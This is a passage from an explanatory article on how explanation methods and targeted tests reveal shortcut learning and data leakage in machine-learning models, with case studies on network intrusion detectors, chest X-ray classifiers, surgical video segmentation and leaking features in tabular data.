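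The tree first checked whether byte 49 was at most 17. If so, it almost always classified the file as VPN, and otherwise as not VPN. It used bytes 43 and 47 to classify the few exceptions. The researchers examined the recordings to find out what these bytes meant. Each file began with 40 bytes of information about the recording. In the non-VPN files, an Ethernet header came next, containing the hardware addresses of the two machines. About 90% of the VPN files had no Ethernet header, so the Internet Protocol (IP) header came next instead. From byte 40 onwards, the same position therefore held different information in the two classes.

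| Byte | Most VPN files | Non-VPN files |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | Part of the packet's length | Part of the receiver's hardware address |
| 47 | Part of the fragment offset, used to reassemble split packets | Part of the sender's hardware address |
| 49 | Protocol number | Part of the sender's hardware address |

The protocol number was 6 or 17 in the VPN files, depending on which of two common protocols the packet used. In the other files, byte 49 could have any value from 0 to 255, depending on who made the machine's network card and which unit it was. It happened to be above 17 for all but two of the machines, so the tree needed a second test to identify those two. Neither the protocol nor the network card has anything to do with whether traffic passes through a VPN.

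The researchers then tested the network itself by changing bytes 43, 47 and 49 in the VPN files to resemble those in non-VPN files. According to the tree, the network should have misclassified every VPN file. Its average F1 score did not change, so they altered longer stretches of bytes.

| Bytes altered | Network's average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
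| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The network could also use other cues, and it did no better than a coin flip only when the researchers altered the first 128 bytes, about a sixth of the input. This test doesn't prove that every useful cue in those bytes was spurious. The headers often end before byte 128, so the altered bytes probably included the start of some messages. Heavy editing can also cause errors simply because the edited files look unlike anything in the network's training data.

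### Why perfect fidelity is not enough

A simpler model can match a network's predictions perfectly and still be wrong about how the network makes them. Suppose three bytes each separate the two classes perfectly, and a network goes with the majority of the three. A tree needs only one of the bytes to match the network on every file. If someone changes that byte in all the VPN files, the tree gets all of them wrong, while the network still gets them right by two votes to one.

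Fidelity therefore depends on the inputs used to measure it. If the cues always occur together in the dataset, agreement on that dataset cannot show which of them the black box uses. The VPN tree identified cues that were sufficient to reproduce the network's answers but that the network did not need. The tree was still useful because it led the researchers to the misaligned headers.

A stronger requirement would be that the tree and the black box agree on every input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls this functional equivalence and cites a method by Vidal and Schiffer that converts a random forest into a single equivalent tree. A tree equivalent to the VPN network would have correctly predicted the effect of changing the three bytes. But it would probably be far too large to read, and even checking whether a given tree is equivalent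 to a forest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Attacks that all looked the same

Another Trustee case study illustrates that mismatches between a tree and its black box can be easy to overlook. Heartbleed was a flaw in encryption software that made a server reply with a large piece of its memory when an attacker sent a short message with a false length. Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on CIC-IDS-2017, a popular dataset of simulated attacks, using 78 features of each connection. The forest detected Heartbleed with an F1 score of 1.0, but this was already weak evidence because the test data contained only three Heartbleed connections.

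The full tree had 899 nodes (questions and answers), too many to read. Pruned to its top three branches, it identified Heartbleed only by whether the server had sent a packet larger than about 12,000 bytes. When the researchers removed that feature, the total waiting time between the server's packets identified the attack almost as well. These times were unusually long because the attack tool had never closed its connections between messages.

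Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool but closed the connection after each successful one. The forest detected none of them, and its F1 fell to 0, which shows that it had not learned to recognise Heartbleed in general. The result also casts doubt on the tree as an explanation of the forest, although the researchers do not comment on this. The new attacks produced server packets of about the same size as before, so the tree's first split should still have caught them. The forest must also have depended on something else, most likely the timing. A large reply is a real consequence of the attack, so the feature at the top of the tree was arguably the least spurious one available.

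The same dataset contained an even more obvious cue. nPrintML, a published system that uses every bit of the packet headers as a separate feature (4,480 in total), scored an F1 of 0.999 on these attacks. Its tree relied mainly on the time-to-live field, a counter that starts at a value set by the sender's operating system and drops by one at every router. The attacks came from machines outside the network and the harmless traffic from machines inside it. Most attacks also came from a computer whose counter started at 64, while the counter on the computer used for flooding attacks started at 128. The field therefore revealed which computer had sent the packet.

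Jacobs and colleagues removed this field and retrained the model, then kept removing the next most important features and retraining until only the bits of the TCP options header field remained. The model still reached 0.990. This shows that the dataset contained so many redundant cues that deleting the ones in the tree would not have fixed the model. It doesn't show that the original model used the options field, because they retrained the model each time.

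A test on real traffic supported this. The researchers recorded about 12 hours of traffic on a university campus and labelled it with a conventional, rule-based detector. The original model's average F1 was 0.282, and it recognised none of the 1,344 attempts to overload a server. Some of the drop could come from errors in the labels, or from differences in the attacks themselves. But the failure on port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services, had a clear cause. The model recognised these scans by the absence of a second packet, and most scanners on the campus network did send one.

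By 2025, Trustee's developers had examined nine models from eight papers whose results they could reproduce. Willinger and colleagues call a model credible if it also works in new settings and people can understand its decisions, and they report that none of the nine was credible. They traced every problem to how the training data was collected, generated, represented or used. The nine models were not a random sample, so we can't infer from them how common such failures are. Willinger and colleagues also acknowledge that decision trees can't imitate every black box.

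### When Trustee and SHAP disagree

In *Evaluating The Explainability of … Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kumar and Thing (2024) independently evaluated Trustee and found several models it could not copy. They applied Trustee and SHAP to four detectors, using a recording of Mirai, malicious software that takes over cameras and other connected devices.

The agreement score compares the two methods on the inputs that follow a given branch of the tree. It is the share of the branch's features that are also among the features with the highest SHAP values for those inputs, averaged over three branches. Fidelity here is R².

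| Detector | Fidelity of full tree | Fidelity of top ten branches | Agreement with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 | 0.721 | 0.167 |
| HorusEye | −1.365 | about 0 | 0.381 |
| ENIDrift | 0.715 | about 0 | 0.0 |
| HELAD | 0.0 | 0.0 | not measured |

Kumar and Thing conclude that the explanations conflict for Kitsune and ENIDrift but agree for HorusEye. The HorusEye result means little because its tree imitated the detector worse than a constant prediction would have, so SHAP was compared with an unfaithful account of the detector. The Kitsune score is also uncertain, since the paper's scores for the three branches (0.4, 0.6 and 0.1) average 0.37, not the reported 0.167.

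The score may also exaggerate the conflict. Kitsune's 115 features are the same 23 statistics calculated over five time windows, so many are nearly interchangeable. Both methods ranked packet counts among the most important features, but they ranked different versions of the count highly. This counts as a disagreement in the score, although an engineer would draw much the same conclusion from either version.

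Some disagreement is normal even when both methods work properly. A tree needs only one of several redundant features to separate the data, while SHAP may divide the credit among all of them. SHAP also compares each input with a baseline, whereas the tree splits the whole dataset. A conflict is therefore a reason to test both sets of features on the model, but it doesn't show which method is right.

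Such a test already existed for Kitsune. Jacobs and colleagues had extracted a tree with a fidelity of 0.99, perhaps because they used a balanced selection of packets. The tree relied mainly on how many packets a device sent. When they spread the attack's packets out over time, Kitsune's anomaly scores fell into the range of normal traffic. Kumar and Thing did the same with HorusEye, whose low-fidelity tree relied on packet sizes. HorusEye's scores also fell, though less sharply, so the tree had missed a dependence on packet rates.

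### A shortcut lost in pruning

A high fidelity score can also hide a shortcut that matters for only a few inputs. In *Building Trust in Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems Through XAI Methods* (Fu, 2026), a neural network checks messages between a car's components for attacks, classifying 64 messages at a time. The full Trustee tree had 95 nodes. Pruning reduced it to a single rule, which predicted an attack if two messages with the same identifier arrived on the same connection within 3.41 milliseconds of each other. This rule is sensible for detecting attacks that inject extra messages.

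The pruned tree matched the network on 96.1% of 10,000 test windows, slightly more than the full tree's 95.4%. But always answering "no attack" would have matched the network on 89%, because the network flagged only 1,096 windows as attacks. The pruned tree missed 376 of those windows.

Checking fidelity separately for each leaf, as *ReasonX* (2026) does, would not have helped much here. The leaf's label matched the network's output for 98% of the windows in the "attack" leaf and 96% of those in the "no attack" leaf. The "no attack" leaf contained so many windows that the missed alarms hardly lowered its score.

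The pruned tree missed all 141 alarms that the network had raised for attacks through the car's diagnostic system, while the full tree missed only one. The full tree had a separate branch that classified any window with messages from the connection can9 as an attack. Of the 147 windows that reached this branch, 140 were diagnostic attacks. Pruning removed the branch because it handled so few windows. Ranking the branches separately for each kind of attack would probably have kept it.

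SHAP supported the deleted rule. For the windows in that branch, can9 was the most important of the 82 features, while for the windows in the pruned tree's two leaves it ranked 73rd and 58th. Fu concludes that the network uses this shortcut. The agreement makes that likely, since SHAP analysed the network and not the tree. A direct test would remove can9 and measure how well the network still detects diagnostic attacks, but Fu leaves this to future work.

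## Confirming a suspicion and tracing it to its source

Developers can test an explanation such as Fu's by removing the suspected feature, inserting it, predicting from it alone, retraining without it, or trying the model on data from elsewhere. These tests measure different things, and each can give misleading results.

| Test | Result that supports the suspicion | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
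| Insert the feature into cases without it | Predictions move towards the label it goes with | The edit itself may look strange to the model |
| Remove or mask it | Predictions move away from that label | The gap looks unnatural, or another cue fills in |
| Predict from the feature alone | The score is well above chance | The data offers a shortcut, but the model may not use it |
| Retrain without it | The score falls | A substitute cue can keep the score up |
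| Test on data from elsewhere | The score falls | Patients and labels differ too, and some shortcuts work in both places |

Of these tests, only inserting or removing the feature isolates its effect on the original model. The spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues comes from an insertion test. Both kinds of edit produce inputs that no scanner would. Covering a marker with a black rectangle removes the marker but adds a rectangle, and either change could affect the prediction. Developers can control for this by making edits of the same size in random places and checking whether editing the suspected place changes the prediction more. A negative result is also weak evidence when cues are redundant, as with the VPN network that was unaffected by changes to the three bytes in its tree.

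*Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the lungs unchanged while varying everything around them. But its test-phase measure, "framing sensitivity", is the share of a heatmap that falls outside the lungs. The heatmap is itself an explanation, so the measure can't confirm what an earlier explanation suggested. The training method also rewards the classifier for heatmaps that look like lung outlines, so a heatmap confined to the lungs after training is weak evidence that the classifier ignores the background.

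Developers can test for a suspected shortcut without editing images by excluding the cases that contain it. Jiménez-Sánchez, Skovdal and colleagues, in *Shortcuts in Public Medical Image Datasets*, report an overall AUROC of 0.93 for detecting collapsed lungs, but 0.89 on images without chest drains and 0.96 on images with them. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also found lower performance on two public datasets after excluding images with drains. This method uses only real images, but those with and without drains may differ in other ways. For example, doctors may leave small collapses undrained, and small collapses are harder to see.

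Predicting the label from the suspected feature alone shows how well a model could score by using the shortcut. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the NIH, and ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital. This ranking reached an AUROC of 0.861 without using the images. As an illustration, suppose hospital A supplied 90% of the pneumonia cases and 20% of the other patients, and hospital B supplied the rest. If we pair a random patient who has pneumonia with a random patient who doesn't, the first comes from A and the second from B in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of pairs. In another 26%, both come from the same hospital, which counts as a tie worth half a point. The AUROC is therefore 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85.

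The neural network's own scores come closer than the hospital ranking to proving that it used the hospital to make predictions. Its AUROC was 0.931 on the pooled test set, 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The pooled score can exceed both others only if the network did better on pairs of patients from different hospitals than on pairs from the same hospital. On X-rays from Indiana, it scored 0.815.

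Retraining without a feature tests how well a model can predict from the remaining data. When Jacobs and colleagues kept deleting header fields from the attack data, each new model used another cue. The original model may therefore have relied on the removed feature even if the score stays the same after retraining.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020, several teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and ran most of these tests on them.

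They built the first dataset in the usual way, taking all the images without COVID-19 from the NIH (112,120 X-rays from one hospital) and all the images with it from a GitHub collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the label perfectly. A second dataset seemed less prone to this problem because both classes came from the Valencia region of Spain. However, its 96,270 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single hospital, while the 1,596 with it came from several hospitals and were recorded in a different period.

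The networks trained on the first dataset did well on new images from the same sources, but they lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. If that means half of the margin above chance (0.5), an internal AUROC of 0.99 would fall to about 0.75 externally. The networks trained on the Spanish data also did well internally and poorly on the other dataset, so taking both classes from one region was not enough to make them generalize. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the same pattern with richer data.

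A drop like this can have causes other than shortcut learning, and DeGrave and colleagues checked two. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network didn't explain it. The labels also differed, because images chosen for publication probably show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

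The heatmaps came from Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images, here X-rays without COVID-19. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers (letters marking left or right), and in other images arrows, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm.

The researchers then trained a generative adversarial network, a system that learns to produce realistic images, to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. It made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class. Since the network had learned from the datasets and not from the classifiers, its edits show how the datasets differ. The changed predictions show that at least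 some of those differences affected the classifiers' output, but not which ones, because the network changed many features at once.

To separate them, DeGrave and colleagues edited single features by hand and compared each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. The last column follows from the p-values they report.

| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
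|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Negative image's shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

A change of 13.85 in the log odds multiplies the odds by about a million. These numbers are for individual images, so they show that a marker could overwhelm the other evidence, but not how often it did.

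Some of the performance that remained in the external test, on images from new hospitals, could still have come from shortcuts that existed in both datasets. Networks could recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both, and patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much the shared cues contributed.

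### Hiding the lungs

A test for a cue chosen in advance can't find other cues. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, avoided this by hiding the part of the image that a doctor would need. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, the Spanish hospital collection in DeGrave's second dataset, and trained five networks to recognise five conditions. They trained one network on full images and two on images with the lungs blacked out, using either the exact lung outline or a rectangle around it. They trained the other two on only the regions removed from those images.

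For fluid around the lungs, all five versions reached an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.93 when tested on images masked the same way. Even for pneumonia, the network that never saw the lungs or the rectangle around them scored at least 0.74. A simple model given only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 for fluid and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the masked images contained useful information beyond these three facts.

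Some of that information could have been medical, since fluid collects next to the lungs and the heart remains visible when only the exact area of the lungs is blacked out. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 images. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the conditions, and the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart. With a single reader and three images per condition and mask, the test can't rule out subtle medical evidence, but the networks were clearly using something that the resident could not.

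The network trained on full images also did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs, for all five conditions. This suggests that it used cues outside the lungs, but it may have done worse on the lungs-only images partly because they were less like the images it was trained on. Sourget and colleagues compared the network's internal representations of each masked image and its original. The average similarity was 0.90 without the lungs and 0.76 with only the lungs, where 1 means that the two representations point in the same direction.

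The same test gave a different result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The external photographs in the last column were not masked.

| Network trained on | AUROC, same collection and mask | AUROC, full external photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Full photographs | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Only the disc, exact outline | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Only the disc, in a rectangle | 0.64 | 0.52 |
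| No disc, exact outline removed | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| No disc, rectangle removed | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Without the disc, the networks performed close to chance, as sound models should. But the network with the best internal score was trained on images that showed the disc's exact outline and therefore its size, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images alone, this network's AUROC jumped to 1.0. Size may not explain the whole jump, because the enlarged area also exposed a rim of retina that the training images had hidden. Still, a heatmap centred on the disc would have looked reassuring even though the network's output depended on the wrong property of the disc, and hiding the relevant region can't reveal a shortcut inside it.

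The external scores are harder to interpret because the networks trained only on masked photographs were tested on full ones. Their low scores may reflect the missing mask as much as the new patients.

### Surgical tools and lighting

In keyhole surgery to remove a gallbladder, a model can colour the video to show where cutting is safe and where it is dangerous. Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, suspected that such a model would use the surgeon's equipment as a cue, because experienced surgeons keep their cutting tools in the safe zone and point the light there too. The dataset had 2,627 annotated images from 289 operations at 136 institutions, and 2,473 of the images contained tools. Including many institutions did little to prevent the shortcut, because surgeons everywhere work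 in this way.

To test whether the model relied on the tools, the researchers found 23 short video clips in which the tools moved but the background hardly did. They chose 50 pairs of frames from each clip and measured how much the model's predictions for the two frames overlapped, using the Dice score (1 for identical areas, 0 for no overlap). The average score was 0.873, and the lowest average for any clip was 0.668. In the published examples, the predicted safe zone grew when a tool was present.

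Using real frames avoids the artificial look of a pasted tool. But the backgrounds are only nearly identical, and a tool hides the tissue beneath it, so even a good model would score slightly below 1. To help separate these effects, the researchers retrained the model on images with pictures of tools pasted at random positions, which broke the link between tool and safe zone.

| Added to each training image | Average consistency |
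|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.873 |
| Two black tool shapes | 0.879 |
| Two real tool pictures | 0.908 |

If covering some of the tissue had been enough, the black shapes should have helped about as much. On further videos, the retrained model's advantage grew with the distance between the tool positions in the two frames, which also points to the tools as the cause.

To test the effect of lighting, the researchers brightened a random spot in each test image, 50 times per image. When the spot lay in the predicted safe zone, the model relabelled as safe 5% of the pixels it had marked as dangerous. This fell to 1.5% after training with random bright spots. Neither repair noticeably changed the ordinary segmentation score, because the test operations had the same patterns as the training operations.

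### Finding the stage that introduced the cue

Confirming that a model uses a marker doesn't explain why the marker predicts the disease. The cause can lie in how the cases were chosen, recorded or labeled, or in how the files were prepared, and each leaves different evidence.

| Stage | Typical signature | Metadata needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The cue predicts the label across sources but not within one | Hospital, ward, date, age, sex, rule for including cases |
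| Recording | The cue follows a device, setting or operator | Device model, beam direction, exposure settings, technician |
| Labelling | The association changes when someone else labels the same cases | Labeller, labelling method, date, evidence available at the time |
| Preprocessing | The cue is in the model's input but not in the original file | Original files, file formats, crop and padding settings, script version |

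The problem with the clinic's mark in the earlier example could have arisen at any of several stages. If every X-ray from that clinic has the mark, the mark can't separate sick from healthy patients there. It predicts disease only because the clinic contributed more sick patients, so the problem is in the sampling. If the clinic's staff put the mark mainly on X-rays where they had already found something, the problem is in the recording, and adding more patients from the clinic won't help. If the original files have no mark, a script must have added it.

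The quickest check is usually to compare the original files with the model's inputs. This would have revealed the blue padding around the aeroplane photographs and the misaligned headers in the VPN data. If the cue is already in the originals, developers can tabulate it against the label separately for each hospital, device and labeller. DeGrave and colleagues checked the labelling stage by relabelling the Spanish X-rays, and the result suggested that the labels were not the source.

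Sampling faults often arise when someone combines two collections. In some COVID-19 datasets, all the other pneumonia cases came from children, while the COVID-19 patients had a wide range of ages, so a model could do well by estimating age. Tabulating age by class would reveal this in minutes if the dataset's creators kept the ages.

Recording differences are harder to see because they can affect every pixel. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, built detectors for two of them, contrast and sharpness. They randomly divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two groups and changed the sharpness of one group. A network trained to separate the groups could learn only sharpness, since neither group showed disease. They made a contrast detector the same way, then tested whether each detector could separate COVID-19 images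 from the rest in other datasets.

Before using the detectors, Zhang and colleagues tested them on a dataset from Henry Ford Health, where both classes came from the same hospitals and months. The AUROC stayed between 0.47 and 0.56, but reached 1.00 when they planted a difference between the classes. This precaution matters because detectors can give false positives. In the *SHORTKIT-ML* benchmark, three of the detection methods did so on every synthetic dataset without a shortcut.

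On COVIDx, a popular public collection, the sharpness detector scored 0.84 and the contrast detector 0.81. On three collections curated by medical professionals, both scored between 0.45 and 0.56. A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx had an internal AUROC of 1.00 but only 0.57 to 0.61 on those three collections. A model trained on the Henry Ford data had a lower internal AUROC of 0.78 but performed much better on the same three collections, scoring 0.75 to 0.79.

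The detectors show that COVIDx has a contrast and sharpness problem, but not that the problem caused the whole drop, because the two training sets differed in many other ways. They also don't identify the stage at which the problem arose. A scanner, the manufacturer's software and a later file conversion can all change contrast, and only the original files and device records can distinguish these causes. Cropping to the lungs doesn't help, because the contrast inside the lungs is affected too. Tools such as AutoQC, introduced in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, give developers an overview of a collection before training and suggest images for manual review.

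### When the cue is also evidence

Tracing a cue to its source doesn't always settle what to do about it, as the direction of the X-ray beam shows. The beam usually enters from the back when patients can stand. When they are in bed, it enters from the front, which makes the heart look larger. DeGrave and colleagues treat this direction as a confounder. But the radiology resident in the masking study repeatedly lacked this information, and noted on one image that the diagnosis would be "heavily dependent" on it.

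Both interpretations are right. A model needs the beam direction to correct the apparent size of the heart, just as the model in an earlier example needed age to interpret blood pressure, but it can also use the direction as a sign that the patient is too ill to stand. Predicting from the direction alone would reveal its association with illness, and editing an image to look like the other view would change the output of a good model as well as a bad one.

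A radiologist can test this more precisely by comparing a bedside image with another image in which the heart looks equally large. A model that corrects for the beam should give the bedside image the lower risk of an enlarged heart, while a model that treats the bedside view as a sign of illness should give it the higher risk. Many models will do some of both, and to judge whether the correction is large enough, the radiologist needs to know how much larger the bedside view makes a heart look.

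For other cues, the answer depends on who will use the model. SHAP maps by Sourget and colleagues showed that a network for detecting enlarged hearts used both the heart and the pacemaker. Pacemakers are more common in patients with enlarged hearts, so the cue might still work at a new hospital. It would help someone counting heart patients in an archive but, like a chest drain, it adds little for a doctor looking for undiagnosed disease.

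Relying on the surgical tool is more dangerous. When an expert holds the tool, its position is good evidence that the tissue around it is safe to cut. But if a trainee puts it in the wrong place, a model that relies on its position could mark unsafe tissue as safe. Protserov and colleagues expect the harm to fall mostly on trainees, though they have not yet tested the model on trainees' operations.

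## Detecting information leakage

Leaked information will be missing when the model has to make a real prediction, unlike a surgeon's tool, which is still in the image when the model marks the safe zone. How easily an explanation reveals a leak depends on how the information got in. *Leakage in data mining* discusses leaks through features and through training examples. Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023), in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, add several that arise from preprocessing and model selection.

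| Leak | Example | What feature importance usually shows | Better check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature encodes the label or postdates it | A radiologist's notes on the abnormality | One dominant column | Find out when and how each column gets its value |
| Duplicates or related records fall on both sides of the split | Brain scans of siblings | Nothing unusual | Look up the most similar training examples, split by family or patient |
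| The model trains on the future | Sensor readings split at random | Nothing unusual | Split by date |
| Preprocessing uses all the data | Choosing genes before the split | Nothing unusual | Read or analyse the code |

DataEval's software guide *Data Leakage* also counts as leakage the use of a test set that does not represent the population a claim is about. That category would cover many of the hospital and scanner problems described earlier.

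Sasse and colleagues give the example of a radiologist's notes. Experts who label scans as diseased or healthy also write down the size and position of anything they find. A model that gets these notes along with the images will do very well in testing, but it is useless in a clinic that bought it to avoid having an expert look at each scan, because the clinic won't have the notes.

### One leaking column and its copies

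Suppose a bank wants to predict, when someone applies for a loan, whether that person will fail to repay it. The bank trains a model on old loans. One column contains a 1 if the bank sent a collection letter, which clerks enter months after the application, once the borrower has stopped paying. The model is linear:

score = debt + missed bills + 8 × letter

For one borrower who did not repay, the formula for linear models gives these Shapley values:

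| Feature | Weight | This borrower | Average borrower | Shapley value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.0 | 12.5% |
| Missed bills before applying | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 7.5% |
| Collection letter | 8 | 1 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 80% |

Anyone who knows how the bank works will spot the mistake, because the letter column is 0 for everybody on the day of the application. The same borrower would score 4 that day instead of 12.

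But a bank's records probably contain other columns that change at the same time, such as a late fee or a transfer to the collections department. Suppose they always match the letter column, and training divides the weight of 8 equally among them.

| Leaking columns | Weight of each | Share of each | Share of all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 40% | 80% |
| 4 | 2 | 20% | 80% |
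| 8 | 1 | 10% | 80% |

With eight leaking columns, debt ranks first, as a banker would expect, but the model is just as wrong as before. Deleting one leaking column and retraining would not help, because the other seven would take over its weight. Adding up the scores of columns that change together restores the 80%, but someone has to work out which columns to group.

*Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (Upendra, Dorais and colleagues, 2026) tests how well Integrated Gradients finds leaking columns. The model predicts new cases from a set of solved ones, using a database of linked tables. The researchers planted columns derived from the answers, but only in the solved cases, much as the letter column is informative only for old loans. With three such columns in the main table, macro-F1 on one database fell from 0.674 to 0.500.

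Ranking columns by attribution worked well, with an AUROC above 0.9 on all five tasks for telling leaking columns in the main table from ordinary ones. Deciding which columns to delete was harder. On the first database, the researchers' cutoff flagged all three leaking columns, but only about one in six flagged columns was a leak. On the second, it flagged two of the three leaking columns with no false alarms, and on the third it flagged none of the leaking columns. Upendra and colleagues suspect that attribution was sometimes split among similar leaking columns, which kept them below the cutoff.

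Deleting the flagged columns raised the first database's score from 0.500 to 0.589. When the leaking columns were in a neighbouring table instead, they did no harm, but deleting the flagged columns lowered the score from 0.688 to 0.561 because most of them were legitimate. The attributions also came from a simpler model used in place of the final classifier, so they may not match what the final classifier used.

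### When a dominant feature is legitimate

If a model forecasts at 6 a.m. whether a river will flood by noon, the 6 a.m. water level should dominate the explanation. The 11 a.m. level would dominate even more, but it would be a leak because it is measured after the forecast. Both levels predict floods, so no attribution method can be used to distinguish the leak from the legitimate feature without checking when each was measured.

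Checking dates doesn't always reveal leakage, though. Upendra and colleagues recount a case from *Leakage in data mining* in which a model predicted companies' future purchases from archived copies of their websites. Some copies mentioned products that the companies had bought only after the prediction date. Where no earlier version of a site existed, the developers could not filter out the later text. An explanation that highlighted a product's name would have looked sensible despite the leakage.

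Whether a feature counts as leakage sometimes depends on who will use the model. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten kinds of model on a US health survey with 442,067 respondents to identify people who had ever had a heart attack. With all 39 features, every model had an AUROC of about 0.89. They then removed an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan from the features. AUROC fell to about 0.84 for every model, and average precision fell from about 0.42 to 0.26. Because all ten models lost about the same amount, comparing them would not have exposed the leakage.

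Bin Tareaf and colleagues treat both features as consequences of heart disease that has already been diagnosed, which is right for a tool meant to find undiagnosed disease. But angina can also precede a heart attack by years, and a doctor assessing a known heart patient would want a model to use it. The survey asked whether people had *ever* had a heart attack, so the data don't show when it happened. The drop in AUROC doesn't prove leakage either, because removing any good predictor lowers the score. Removing previous stroke as a feature, for example, lowered the models' AUROC by another 0.008.

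### Leaks that leave the ranking looking normal

Sasse and colleagues predicted people's scores on psychological tests from brain scans, using a dataset that includes siblings. Siblings have similar brains and often similar scores. Accuracy was higher when one sibling could be in the training set and another in the test set, because the training data then in effect included noisy copies of some test cases. An attribution method would have highlighted brain connections, which the model is supposed to use, with or without this leakage.

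Explanations based on training examples are more useful here. If the training example that most influenced a prediction often comes from the test person's sister, or is another photograph of the same eye, the test is too easy. The retinal screening model described earlier had this problem until its developers split the data by patient. Developers can find exact copies with a simple search, without an explanation method.

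A correct split does not protect against leaking features. *bioLeak* (2026) demonstrates this with a dataset that has several records per person. The split keeps each person's records together, but adding a column derived from that person's outcomes still raises the score.

Preprocessing leaks can be very hard to see in an explanation. In a dataset of 20 patients, 10 of them ill, with 10,000 "genes" whose values are coin flips, about 59 genes (0.6%) will match the diagnosis in at least 16 patients by luck. If a researcher selects those 59 before splitting the patients into training and test sets, each gene will also match about 80% of the test patients, because it was chosen partly for matching them. A majority vote of the 59 genes will be right almost every time on the test patients but only half the time on new patients. The explanation would show 59 genes with similar, moderate importance,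 which looks like a plausible biological finding.

Sasse and colleagues describe a study that reported 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain scans. The journal article was later retracted because its feature selection was prone to leakage.

Other preprocessing leaks matter less. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effects of different leaks on 2,047 datasets. Rescaling the features using all the data, and similar steps, raised the AUROC by less than 0.005. Leaks that let a model memorise individual cases raised it by more than 0.07 at extreme settings. Developers with little time should therefore probably look for duplicates before they worry about rescaling. Feature selection on a small dataset with thousands of columns is an exception, as the coin flips show.

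One preprocessing leak, target encoding, does tend to show up as a dominant feature. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) uses this method, which replaces a category with the average outcome of its members, as a test case. In the bank's data, a postcode would become the share of borrowers there who failed to repay. If only one borrower lives in a postcode, that share is the borrower's own outcome, and the model can read the answer directly from the feature.

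### Looking for leaks in the code

The gene example comes down to the order of two lines in a program: one selects the features, the other splits the data. Static code analysis looks for mistakes like this by examining a program without running it. AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues (2025), in *LeakageDetector*, built a plugin for a popular Python editor on top of an existing command-line tool. It looks for three problems:

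- The training and test sets share data.
- Code transforms or selects features before splitting the data.
- Code uses the same test set for several evaluations.

Repeated evaluation matters because a developer who picks the best of many models by test score has used the test set to choose the model, so its score is likely to be too high.

The plugin highlights suspicious lines and offers a quick fix. For feature selection, it moves the split above the selection. For repeated evaluation, it only renames the variables and adds a reminder to load new test data. AlOmar and colleagues tried the plugin with eight volunteers and did not measure its accuracy separately, so the trial is better evidence of its convenience than of how many leaks it finds.

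Code analysis also cannot determine what a column means. AlOmar and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts yearly salary from a table that includes monthly salary. The code would contain no error, but a feature explanation would reveal the leak at once, so it makes sense to use both methods.

### A water-quality label made from its own inputs

In *AquaSense-ICS*, Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026) audited the first release of their dataset and found several leaks. The dataset combines 23,688 readings from sensors in and above a water container with a simulated pipe network and artificially generated rows. The original task was to classify water quality as poor, good or very good, which a random forest did almost perfectly.

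A fixed rule produced the labels from eight columns, all of which were also inputs to the model. The other 20 inputs were altered copies of four of those columns. A single decision tree trained on the eight columns recovered the labels with 99.5% accuracy.

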